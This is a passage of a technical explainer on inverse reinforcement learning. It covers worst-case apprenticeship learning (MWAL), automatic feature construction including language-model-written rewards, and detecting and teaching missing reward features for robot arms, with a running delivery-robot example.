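Since β is less than 1, a feature loses weight when the latest policy does well on it, so the solver chooses the next policy with more weight on the others. Suppose the robot's learner runs for 100 rounds and treats each day as a single decision, so that γ = 0. Lawn and Street tie in the first round. If the solver returns Lawn, the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.493 for urgent parcels and 0.507 for ordinary ones. Street is then the best plan, and choosing it returns both weights to 0.5. The algorithm keeps alternating and ends with 50 rounds of each plan, which is the best mixture.

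Syed and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(ψ) ≥ V(πE) + v* − ε

if there are at least 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))² demonstrations and at least 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) rounds. The number of rounds grows much more slowly with the number of features than in Abbeel and Ng's bound. Going from 50 features to 100 adds about 18%, where the earlier bound more than doubles.

The quantity ε′ is a third of what remains of the tolerance ε after subtracting several errors:

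ε′ = (ε − 2εF − εP − 2εH − 2εR/(1 − γ)) / 3

Here εF is the error in computing feature expectations, εP the error of the policy optimiser, and εH the error from cutting the demonstrations short. More computation or longer recordings can reduce all three. The last term, εR, is the representation error, which depends only on the features. With γ = 0.9 it is multiplied by 20, so with a representation error of 0.01 the guarantee still allows a shortfall of 0.2.

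Knowing the direction of the recorded features doesn't make up for a missing one, such as the robot's damage feature. An equal mix of Lawn and Street ruins the flower bed every other morning, so its true value is 0.1. That is slightly more than the 0.08 from matching the operator with a mix of Stay, Lawn and Street, but less than half of what the operator earns. The representation error is at least 0.4, so the guarantee permits a loss of at least 0.8, more than the robot can earn in a day.

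### The reckless driver

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with Abbeel and Ng's projection method in a small driving simulator with three lanes and random traffic. Higher values of each feature were always better. The collision feature was 0 when the car touched another car and 1/2 otherwise, and the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the car's three speeds.

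One expert drove at top speed and did not care about collisions. The other, the "bad" expert, drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
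| Projection, from bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduced both experts exactly on these measures. MWAL learned from the bad expert to drive faster and avoid every collision, the opposite of what the expert demonstrated.

For the run with no expert, Syed and Schapire set the expert's feature expectations to zero, so the learner maximised its own reward under the worst possible weights. It drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road. On the three measures, MWAL learned the same behaviour from the bad expert, so those demonstrations seem to have contributed nothing. The robot operator's demonstrations are also unnecessary when only parcels count, because the best mixture without them is still half Lawn and half Street.

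The fast expert affected the result, partly for the worse. After watching it, the learner still hit a car every two seconds, while the learner with no expert hit none. The adversary could put all the weight on speed, so the learner had to keep up with an expert who always drove at top speed. The method corrects an expert's faults only as far as it can without giving up anything the expert does well, even if that strength matters very little.

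### Improvements beyond the guarantee

The fast expert also shows that a learner can improve on the expert even when v* is zero. The expert already drives at top speed, so no policy can be faster, and MWAL was guaranteed only to match the expert. It still had fewer than half as many collisions as the expert.

The same happens with the robot if the damage feature is available and marked as bad. The operator never causes damage, so no plan can do better on that feature and v* falls to zero. Any mixture with at least 50% Path, at least 40% Street and no Lawn then solves the game. This includes the operator's own behaviour, with its idle mornings, so a solver other than MWAL might return that. MWAL would settle near 56% Path and 44% Street, which has a true value of about 0.27, compared with the operator's 0.24.

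Syed and colleagues found this kind of difference between MWAL and their single linear program, which has the same theoretical guarantee. They used a similar driving simulator and three experts, each as good as possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. The table gives average values over 10,000 random draws of the true weights.

| Expert | Expert's value | Linear program | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
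| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids cars | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both methods beat all three experts on average, but MWAL did so by a much larger margin. Syed and colleagues suggest that the linear program returns a poor choice among policies that are all better than the expert's, and that MWAL may be better than its theory implies. They recommend MWAL when the expert may be far from optimal, even though the linear program is much faster.

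### Prior knowledge, not mixing

These improvements come from knowing each feature's direction, not from MWAL's use of a mixed policy. The projection method also returns a mixed policy, and it copied the bad driver's collisions. In the robot example, the game's solution differs from the earlier matching mixture only in using the 20% of mornings when the robot was idle for Lawn and Street. The only new information behind this change is that more deliveries are better.

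The linear program provides further evidence, because its single stationary policy still beat the experts. In the same driving test, the version of MWAL that returns a stationary policy behaved exactly like the versions that return mixtures.

The guaranteed gain depends on knowing each feature's direction. If the designer does not know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Any advantage over the expert on one is then an equal disadvantage on the other, so the smallest advantage cannot be above zero. If every feature comes with its negative, v* is zero, and the learner can achieve it only by matching the expert's feature expectations exactly. MWAL would then become another way of imitating the expert, and the robot's learner would have to go back to delivering 0.4 parcels of each kind.

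One uncertain feature is enough to bring v* to zero, although the learner may still improve on the others. Suppose the robot's designer knows that urgent deliveries are good but is unsure whether ordinary ones are. The learner must then keep ordinary deliveries at 0.4, but it can raise urgent ones from 0.4 to 0.6 by choosing Lawn on the remaining mornings.

Marking a feature with the wrong direction is more dangerous than leaving its direction unknown. If a feature's true weight is negative but the designer has marked it as good, the closest admissible weight is zero. The gap between the true weight and zero counts as representation error, and the learner may keep increasing a harmful feature because it treats the increase as an improvement.

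### The price of planning for the worst

Even with the right directions, preparing for the worst weights can greatly lower the true reward. The game rules out Path, the robot's best plan under the true reward, because Path delivers no ordinary parcels and the adversary could put all the weight on those.

Without an expert, planning for the worst case can lead the robot to do nothing. If its damage feature is −1 on a day with damage and 0 otherwise, no plan can guarantee a score above zero, and staying in the depot guarantees zero. Scoring an undamaged day as 1/2 would instead favour a mixture that delivers both kinds of parcel, even though the designer's preferences are the same. With an expert, the choice of zero point doesn't matter because it cancels when the robot's score is compared with the expert's.

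Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, criticise worst-case methods, including Syed and colleagues' linear program, for producing overly cautious policies. Their examples of excessive caution include a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They start from a probability distribution over rewards, which Bayesian IRL can supply, and maximise a combination of the average return and the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst few per cent of rewards. The user decides how much weight to give this second term. A designer who thought urgent parcels probably mattered more could then accept some risk of neglecting ordinary ones. However, the result depends on the probabilities, which come from demonstrations interpreted through a behavioural model, whereas Syed and Schapire's guarantee needs no such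 model.

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, use known directions for a more demanding purpose. Syed and Schapire's learner has to do at least as well as the average demonstration, which it can do while falling short of many individual ones. Shah and colleagues want each of the learner's runs to beat individual demonstrations on every cost feature. Anyone whose costs rise with those features would then find the run at least as acceptable as their own. For each cost feature, their training penalty is

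max(0, α(f − f̃) + 1)

where f is the learner's cost, f̃ is the demonstration's, and α is a positive number that sets the required margin. The penalty disappears only when the learner's cost is lower by at least 1/α, so demonstrations that the learner already beats comfortably stop influencing it.

On a lunar-landing game with demonstrations from non-experts, the main version of the method scored 193 on average, compared with 173 for held-out human demonstrations. Five existing methods scored between −569 and −75. But four other versions of the new method scored below the human demonstrations, so knowing each feature's direction was not enough by itself.

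### When the expert sees more than the learner

A learner can depart from a bad expert only if it can predict where other behaviour would lead. Syed and Schapire mostly assume that the transition probabilities are given. Otherwise, they estimate them from the expert's trajectories and treat any action the expert rarely took as leading to a dead state. This protects the learner from unfamiliar actions but leaves less room to improve on the expert.

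The expert's record can be misleading even about familiar actions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) applies Syed and Schapire's game to settings where the expert may respond to something the learner cannot see. It subtracts the learner's reward from the expert's, so a negative game value means the learner does better. As in the original game, the learner can partly ignore a poor expert and rely on what it knows about the reward.

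The simplest example has no hidden information. A driver chooses the action that keeps a good distance from the car in front 90% of the time, and the learner knows only that more distance is better. If a good distance is worth α, the driver earns 0.9α on average. The learner chooses that action every time and earns α, whatever positive number α is.

In the second example, the driver can see the brake lights of the car in front, but the drone filming the road cannot. The driver accelerates when the other car isn't braking and holds back when it is, so it always keeps a good distance. In the footage, both actions always work, so the learner concludes that the choice doesn't matter. The game value calculated from the footage is zero, which should mean that the learner will match the driver. But if the learner always accelerates, it keeps a good distance only half the time and earns 0.5α, while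 the driver earns α.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proposed a way to avoid this error. The designer draws a diagram of which variables influence which, including where there may be hidden causes. The learner then considers only policies whose results it can calculate from the recordings and the diagram, which sometimes means ignoring a variable it could observe. It plays the same game among these policies, and MWAL can solve it when the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the results of every useful policy are impossible to calculate this way, more recordings of the same kind will not help.

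Ruan and colleagues tested the approach on drone recordings of German highways. Their method used the fact that the expected reward always moved in one direction as certain variables increased. It did better than the human driver, while a causal copying method matched the driver and both ordinary copying and ordinary IRL did worse than the driver. The researchers had defined the reward themselves, so this information was certain to be correct. In a separate simulation of driving with no limit on the number of steps, their method again did best but only matched the expert.

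## Highway driving with unsuitable features: constructing better ones from demonstrations

Knowing which features are good or bad doesn't help if the features leave out what the expert cares about. Designers often have only a long list of raw measurements, most of them irrelevant. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) introduced FIRL, a method that builds its own features from such a list, and tested it on simulated highway driving.

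The simulated car can travel at up to four times the speed of other traffic. The raw measurements, called component features, are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or whether it is driving at speed 1. Both experts drive fast, but the "lawful" driver slows down in the right-hand lane, while the "outlaw" slows down near police.

### Why a list of measurements is not enough

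A weighted sum of components cannot express either style. Suppose the reward is a × (driving fast) + b × (near police), where each component is 1 when true and 0 otherwise. Speeding up then changes the reward by a, whether or not police are near. If a is positive, the driver is rewarded for speeding past police cars, and if a is negative, the driver is rewarded for going slowly on an empty road. The outlaw's reward needs a feature that is 1 only when the car is both fast and near police, the logical conjunction of the two components.

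The delivery robot has the same problem if nobody records damage. Suppose its log shows whether it is on soil and whether it is inside the garden fence. The robot does damage in the flower bed, which is soil inside the fence. It does no harm on the soil verge outside the fence, which it crosses when it goes round the garden, or on the customer's doorstep, which is paved and inside the fence.

With neither component, the representation error is 0.4. The best separate weights, about −0.13 for each component, only reduce it to 0.13, because they wrongly penalise the verge and the doorstep by that amount and understate the damage to the flower bed by just as much. A single feature for "on soil and inside the fence" reduces the error to zero.

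### Growing features on a tree

FIRL starts with no features and alternates between fitting a reward and building features for it:

1. Find a reward for every state that makes the demonstrated actions optimal. Many rewards do, so choose the one that the current features can approximate most closely.
2. Grow a regression tree that predicts this reward from the components. The tree sorts states by a series of yes-or-no questions about single components, chosen so that states needing different rewards end up in different groups.
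3. Turn each final group into a feature that is 1 for the states in the group and 0 for all others. Then return to step 1 with these features.

For the outlaw, one branch of the tree might split first on whether a police car is near and then on whether the outlaw is driving fast. The group at the end of that branch represents the conjunction of these two conditions, which the weighted sum could not express.

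The reward in step 1 does not have to be a weighted sum of the current features, so any mismatch between the two shows where the features are too coarse. Components that do not help predict the reward never enter the tree, so the method discards irrelevant ones.

FIRL returns both the reward and the features, so, as Levine and colleagues point out, the reward can be used in any new environment where the components are well defined. Abbeel and Ng's mixed policy cannot be reused this way, because its guarantee covers only the environment in which the expert acted. FIRL does not need hand-made features, but it does need components rich enough to build the right ones, a model of the environment, and an expert who acts optimally.

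### Results on a new stretch of road

Levine and colleagues tested the learned rewards on a stretch of highway not used in training. One rival method, maximum margin planning, finds a weighted sum of the given features under which the demonstration scores higher than the alternatives by a margin. The table gives the lawful driver's result first and the outlaw's second. Disagreement is the percentage of mispredicted actions, and distance is the gap between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations.

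| Method | Disagreement (%) | Distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2.41 / 2.38 |
| FIRL | 22.9 / 24.2 | 0.025 / 0.027 | 2.31 / 2.38 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0 / 27.2 | 0.111 / 0.096 | 1.07 / 1.06 |
| Boosted margin planning | 27.2 / 26.7 | 0.113 / 0.090 | 1.07 / 1.06 |
| Boosted, starting from one speed feature | 24.1 / 24.8 | 0.088 / 0.073 | 2.41 / 2.54 |
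| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6 / 39.3 | 0.202 / 0.164 | 1.05 / 1.06 |
| Random | 42.7 / 41.4 | 0.220 / 0.184 | 1.05 / 1.05 |

FIRL drove at close to the experts' speeds and differed from the experts roughly a quarter as much as maximum margin planning did. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did little better than a random policy. It had reproduced five driving styles in 2004, but with 15 features chosen for the task and in the same simulator it had learned in.

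FIRL still chose a different action from the expert almost a quarter of the time. Many of these differences may not matter much, since its overall driving was so similar to the expert's.

Boosting was an earlier way of constructing features. Ratliff and colleagues introduced it in 2007 as an extension of maximum margin planning. It trains a classifier to tell states on the expert's path from states on the best path under the current reward, and the classifier's output becomes a new feature. On the highway task it made almost no difference, because there were too many irrelevant components. Levine and colleagues gave boosting an advantage by starting it with a single speed feature they knew to be relevant. The car then kept up its speed, but the lawful version sometimes sped in the right-hand lane and the outlaw version often sped past police.

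They suggest that boosting failed because it compares only two paths, while FIRL fits a reward to the entire state space. The comparison favours FIRL because its designers chose a task with many irrelevant components, but an engineer who records everything a car's sensors measure would face much the same task.

### Gaussian processes and imperfect drivers

FIRL's weakness is that it assumes the expert is optimal. It treats every mistake in the demonstrations as a constraint on the reward, and with enough components the tree can usually satisfy it. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun gave FIRL imperfect demonstrations on a grid of coloured objects, and it learned a needlessly complicated reward under which the expert's mistakes would have been optimal.

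Their replacement, GPIRL, models the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. The kernel defines how strongly the rewards of two states with feature values x and x′ vary together:

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

Here β sets the overall scale of the rewards and λₖ is the relevance of feature k. Suppose two of the robot's states differ only in the colour of the parcel's label, recorded as 0 or 1. If the colour has relevance 0, they must have the same reward. If it has relevance 4, the correlation between their rewards is exp(−2), or about 0.14, so the rewards can differ widely. GPIRL learns the relevances from the demonstrations, with a penalty that pushes those of unneeded features towards zero. The reward can be any smooth function of the remaining features, including one in which speed is bad only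 near police.

GPIRL allows for mistakes by using the maximum-entropy model of the expert. In this model, an expert choosing between two actions picks the worse one 47% of the time if its expected total reward is lower by 0.1, and 5% of the time if it is lower by 3. GPIRL therefore doesn't need to adjust the reward to explain small mistakes.

The method then chooses the rewards and relevances that maximise

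log P(demonstrations | reward) + log P(reward, relevances)

The second term is larger for simpler rewards. A complicated reward that explains one odd action raises the first term slightly but lowers the second, so GPIRL usually treats the action as noise.

In the grid of coloured objects, the reward was positive within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. With two colours on a 32 by 32 grid, the learner had 128 yes-or-no features. From 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that worked as well as the true one and carried over to new arrangements of objects. It continued to do so as more irrelevant colours were added.

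The highway results show why testing on new roads is important. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than FIRL and maximum-entropy IRL on the training road, but much better on new roads. The older methods had learned to drive reasonably well using a reward built from the wrong features. Nobody could have detected this from their driving on the original road.

The computer-generated demonstrations came from the same error model that GPIRL assumes, so they were an easy test of its tolerance for mistakes. Levine and colleagues also recorded people driving in the simulator. GPIRL performed about as well on these human demonstrations, which is better evidence that the error model is reasonable. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for methods that represent reward as a weighted sum of features. If a designer already has good features, they expect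 maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL.

GPIRL's computing time grows with the cube of the number of reference states used to represent the reward. Its search can also end at a poor solution, so it may need several restarts.

### Polynomials and neural networks

A designer can also generate candidate features mechanically. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, form polynomials of the state variables and select those whose totals over a trajectory correlate with the trajectory's probability. Matching these features makes the learner match more than the average of each state variable. For example, squared speed would distinguish the driver who always travels at 60 kilometres per hour from the mixture of trips at 40 and 80, because the average squared speed is 3,600 for the driver and 4,000 for the mixture.

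Neural networks compute the reward directly from the raw state, learning their own internal features instead of relying on hand-made ones. The best-known approach is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. It trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses the network's output as the reward. Such methods need many demonstrations, because with too few the network picks up coincidences in irrelevant parts of the state. The resulting reward is also hard for a person to inspect.

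### Language models that choose the features

Unlike demonstrations, language models provide general knowledge about what people care about. The most cautious way to use one is to have it select from the existing measurements.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model receives the instruction and a description of the state, and marks each component as relevant or irrelevant. These marks form a mask, m, with mⱼ = 1 if component j is relevant. A neural network then learns the reward by maximum-entropy IRL, with an added penalty:

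Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with component j changed at random) − r(s)|

The penalty is zero if changing a component marked irrelevant leaves the reward unchanged. Deleting these components would be simpler, but a single wrong mark could then remove an essential one. With the penalty, the network can still use a wrongly marked component if the demonstrations support it strongly enough.

In the test task, a robot arm handed over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, with 19 numbers describing the state. Simulated users had 242 possible combinations of preferences about distances and the mug's angle. An earlier method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. Deletion worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model.

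When the instruction was clear, the masks kept every relevant component, but about a fifth of the components they kept were irrelevant. If a user says only "Stay away", the method gives a language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same points, and asks what would explain the difference. This recovered the intended meaning 76% of the time. It raised the share of kept components that were relevant from 53% to 71%, but the share of relevant components that were kept fell from 91% to 88%.

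Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm from two experts who guided it by hand. When they used the learned reward to pick the best of a set of trajectories, the shortfall between the chosen trajectory and the true best was 45% smaller than with the earlier method. With perfect masks, the shortfall was 59% smaller, so errors in the masks removed about a quarter of the possible improvement. The masks came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current models might make fewer errors.

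### Language models that write the reward

A language model can also write new features as code. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), the model receives states from expert demonstrations and from a random agent, and writes several reward functions in Python. A program scores each function by how well it gives high values to the expert's states and low values to the others. The model then revises the better functions after seeing the states they scored wrongly, and the cycle repeats. In some tests, an agent also trains on the best function, and its behaviour supplies new negative examples.

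This resembles FIRL because the code builds conjunctions and other combinations out of raw measurements. But the language model can produce a useful combination in one step, while a tree has to build it one split at a time. People can also read and check the code.

In BabyAI, a set of simulated maze tasks, GRACE used eight expert demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. An agent trained on a single GRACE reward covering many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% using the true reward and 31% using GAIL. The inferred rewards perfectly separated the expert's states from the others on every task, but were not always good for training. On one task invented to rule out memorised answers, the agent succeeded 35% of the time with GRACE's reward and 79% with the true one.

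BabyAI is also an easier inference problem than highway driving. Only the last state of each expert demonstration counted as a positive example, so the code only had to detect a finished task, not weigh one goal against another. On simulated walking robots, GRACE did better than GAIL with 200 demonstrations on some bodies, but scored about 5,800 to 5,900 on a humanoid, where GAIL scored 6,500. Sapora and colleagues think language models have trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers like those describing the robots, and they do not expect code to replace neural networks for raw images.

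PROF, by Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, needs only one expert demonstration, but it also needs a written description of the task and a collection of other recorded behaviour. A language model writes candidate reward functions, and each receives the score

½ × (share of other recordings that do no better than the expert) + ½ × (share of noisy copies that do worse)

The noisy copies are the expert's own demonstration with small random changes. The language model compares the highest- and lowest-scoring functions and suggests improvements.

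Across nine sets of simulated walking data, agents trained on PROF's rewards scored a total of 725, compared with 713 for the best alternative and 692 for the true reward. PROF's lead over the best alternative is small, and it came first on only five of the nine sets. Performance on these tasks peaked after one round of revision and then declined. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline partly to reward hacking, in which the revisions raise the score without improving the reward.

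### Keeping the expert's mistakes out of the code

Masked IRL is partly protected against an expert's mistakes. It uses the same model of error as GPIRL, and the mask makes the network less likely to fit a mistake using irrelevant information. If a person guiding the arm wobbles whenever the table is on the left, and the instruction concerns only the laptop, the table's position should not affect the learned reward. A mistake that involves the laptop could still affect the reward.

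GRACE has an optional step in which the language model removes from noisy demonstrations any states that do not help to complete the task. This step relies on the language model's idea of the task, which may be a better or worse guide than the expert's behaviour. The BabyAI experiments did not test the step on demonstrations from careless experts, because the demonstrations came from a program that solves the mazes optimally.

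PROF instead assumes that no other recording should earn a higher reward than the expert's. Sun and colleagues satisfied this assumption by using the recording with the highest true reward as the expert. The robot's operator would not satisfy it. If PROF's collection included the deliveries of someone who chose Path every morning, PROF would give the true reward a lower score for ranking them above the operator's, and a better score to a reward that valued ordinary parcels more than urgent ones.

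Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, limit the harm that a badly written reward can do. Their system, FLORA, tracks points on the robot's gripper and nearby objects in video. A language model writes a program that turns these movements into a measure of progress, Φ, and a numerical search sets its thresholds and weights using five demonstrations. The learner then receives

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

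where R is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The added terms are a form of potential shaping, so they do not change which policy is best. Mistakes that get into Φ may slow the learner down, but they should not teach it the wrong task. In tests on three real tasks, the same learned reward still worked when Xu and colleagues changed the objects, their positions or the camera angle. However, R has to come from somewhere else, so FLORA does not infer what the expert wants to achieve.

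*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) addresses that part of the problem for simple tasks. Its method, Demo2Reward, uses three expert demonstrations to reword the instruction for a vision-language model that judges success from images. With the original wording, the model often rewarded the robot before it had finished the task. The reworded instructions eliminated these false positives on the demonstration data. This is a limited test because the same demonstrations guided the rewording.

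Many recent systems still rely on a list of features supplied in advance. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a language model turns a driver's explanation into changes in the weights of six fixed features, including speed and the distances to cones, cars and puddles. A driver who complained about something else could change only those weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) accepts features written by hand, learned by a program or suggested by a language model, but it too assumes that the candidates are already available.

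Even a language model that writes features can use only what the robot records. If the robot recorded neither the soil nor the fence, no tree or program could reconstruct the flower bed, and a person would have to supply the missing feature. With richer features, a learner can also find false explanations for an expert's mistakes, which is why FIRL did worse than GPIRL with imperfect demonstrations even though both had the same measurements.

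## A robot arm with a missing feature: detecting the gap and teaching the feature

A robot's reward may lack a feature for something a person cares about, even when the robot's sensors record it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, using a seven-joint robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. In one example, the only feature in the arm's reward is the cup's distance from the table. The arm tilts the cup, so a person takes hold of the arm and turns the cup upright.

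### How a correction changes the wrong weight

The push affects only one moment of the movement. The learner therefore estimates the whole path the person wanted by bending the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. The standard update then compares the two paths:

w ← w + α(f′ − f)

Here f and f′ are the lists of feature totals for the planned path and the bent path, and α is the step size. A feature gains weight if the push increased its total and loses weight if the push reduced it.

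This is reasonable when the person meant to change those features. But turning a cup upright usually also raises or lowers the arm a little. Distance from the table is the only feature available, so the update changes that feature's weight even though the person didn't object to the height. In Bobu and colleagues' example, the arm's path began to oscillate.

The delivery robot can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it has only the parcel features, with the correct weights of 0.4 and 0.2, and therefore plans Lawn. The operator redirects it to Path to save the flower bed. Expected urgent deliveries fall from 1 to 0.8, so with α = 0.6 the weight on urgent parcels falls from 0.4 to 0.28. The robot plans Lawn again, the operator redirects it again, and the weight falls to 0.16. Street now has the highest score, so the robot stops delivering urgent parcels, even though the operator made no mistake.

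When a feature is missing, more feedback can make a robot perform worse. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) tested an existing method that learns from one demonstration and then from a person's choices between pairs of paths. The test simulated 500 people whose rewards depended on three features. With all three features, the existing method outperformed Mehta and Losey's own. But when it lacked one, its performance got worse as the simulated people made more choices, because it treated every choice as information about the other two features.

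Keeping a probability distribution over rewards does not solve the problem. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that such methods estimate which of the available rewards is correct, but not whether any of them is.

### Measuring how well any reward explains the input

The 2020 method makes new use of β, the number in the Boltzmann model that sets how reliably people choose better options. Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights and interpret it as confidence that the available features can explain what the person did. For a demonstrated path x with feature totals f(x), the model is

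P(x | w, β) ∝ exp(β w·f(x))

If some set of weights makes the demonstrated path much better than the alternatives, a large β fits best. If no weights do, the best fit is a β near zero, which makes all paths about equally likely whatever the weights are. The demonstration then provides no evidence about the weights, so the learner keeps its earlier estimate. The weight vector must have length 1, because otherwise doubling it and halving β would give the same probabilities.

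Twelve people tested this by guiding the arm as it moved a cup from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The learner had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the learner inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a distance none of the features measured, the learner had low confidence in every set of weights.

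Corrections need a faster calculation because the arm has to respond during the task. Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push, u, with the gentlest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, u*:

β̂ = d / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here d is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose that d = 2, λ = 1 and height is the only feature. If someone pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 1 sideways, the squared force is 10. A squared force of 9 would have lowered the arm just as far, so β̂ = 1. If the sideways force is 4 instead, the squared force is 25 and β̂ falls to about 0.06. The large sideways force suggests that the person wanted something besides a change in height.

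The standard update then becomes

w ← w + αp(f′ − f)

where p is the probability that the available features explain the push, given β̂ and the change in features. To calculate p, Bobu and colleagues first recorded corrections from 12 people and compared the values of β̂ when the learner did and did not have the relevant feature. If p were 0.1 for the delivery robot, the operator's first correction would lower the weight on urgent parcels by only 0.012.

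In a further study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The new update does not add missing features to the reward, but when the relevant feature was missing, it left the arm's path significantly closer to the correct one than the standard update did (p = 0.001). When the reward included the feature, the two updates did equally well. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new update, but they did not rate the arm as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

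### A missing feature or a clumsy person

A low β̂ shows only that the push was an inefficient way to change the available features. Suppose the person who pushed 3 downwards and 4 sideways only wanted to lower the arm but was standing at an awkward angle. The formula still gives 0.06, just as it does for someone who meant to move the cup sideways. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act.

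Careful people can seem clumsy if a feature measures the task differently from how they think about it. When the 12 demonstrators tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The feature added up the distance over the whole path, so the best path by that measure went straight down to the table and stayed there. A single demonstration did not clearly identify the right weights, but all 12 together did.

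The learner can also make the opposite mistake. From a different starting position, some people who wanted to protect their clothes happened to keep the cup away from the laptop, so the learner inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Adding features makes this mistake more likely, because some combination of them will usually fit a single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues expect larger feature sets to need more varied input, which a wrong reward is less likely to explain.

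It makes sense for the robot to learn less from the push whether the person was clumsy or a feature is missing, but asking the person to teach a new feature is worthwhile only if one is missing.

### Teaching one feature at a time

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use low confidence as the signal to ask for a new feature. Their method, FERL, works as follows:

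1. When the person corrects the arm, estimate β̂. If it is above a threshold, update the weights as usual.
2. If it is below the threshold, ask the person for several feature traces. In each trace, the person guides the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak.
3. Train a neural network to compute the feature from the recorded state.
4. Add the feature to the reward with a weight of zero, apply the original correction again and plan a new path.

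To teach the arm to avoid a laptop, for example, the person starts with the cup directly above the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

People are poor at giving exact numbers to states, but a trace requires only that the feature keeps decreasing. Each state should have a higher value than every later state in the same trace, so a trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons. The network learns a feature φ that makes these comparisons likely under the model

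P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The training also encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. If a trace has to start or end between those values, the person can say so with a rough rating.

The delivery robot's operator could give a trace by driving the robot from the middle of the flower bed to the path. Once the network has learned the damage feature, the robot applies the first correction again. Moving from Lawn to Path reduces damage from 1 to 0, so with α = 0.6 the new feature's weight becomes −0.6. FERL changes only the weight of the feature that the correction affected most, so the weight on urgent parcels stays at 0.4. Lawn now scores −0.2, Street 0.2 and Path 0.32. The robot takes the path after one correction, even though the learned weight on damage is −0.6 and the true weight is −0.4. As with the other ways of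 building features, this works only if the robot already records enough data to locate the flower bed.

### Tests against deep inverse reinforcement learning

In the first experiments, someone familiar with the algorithm taught the seven-joint arm six features, including distance from the table, whether the cup was upright, and how close the arm came to a person. They gave 20 traces for most features and 40 for the two hardest. Bobu and colleagues checked the learned features on 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces. Most closely matched the true features. The least accurate one penalised passing between two objects.

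The network had difficulty when it received both the positions of the joints and objects and the rotation of the robot's hand, because it picked up accidental correlations between them. The researchers therefore gave it only positions or only rotations. Choosing between the two required some knowledge of the missing feature, which an ordinary user's robot would not have.

They then compared FERL with deep IRL, which learned a neural-network reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the arm had one relevant feature and one irrelevant feature but lacked a second, equally important relevant feature. Deep IRL received the same known features and slightly more data, averaging 61 states per demonstration compared with 39 per trace for FERL.

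FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than deep IRL's with every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. An analysis of variance gave F(1, 595) = 335.5 and p < 0.0001, where F compares the difference between methods with the remaining variation in the results. FERL's error fell with more traces, but deep IRL's error showed no such trend with more demonstrations. When the researchers used the learned rewards to plan routes between 100 random pairs of start and end points, FERL's routes also earned more true reward (F(1, 596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001).

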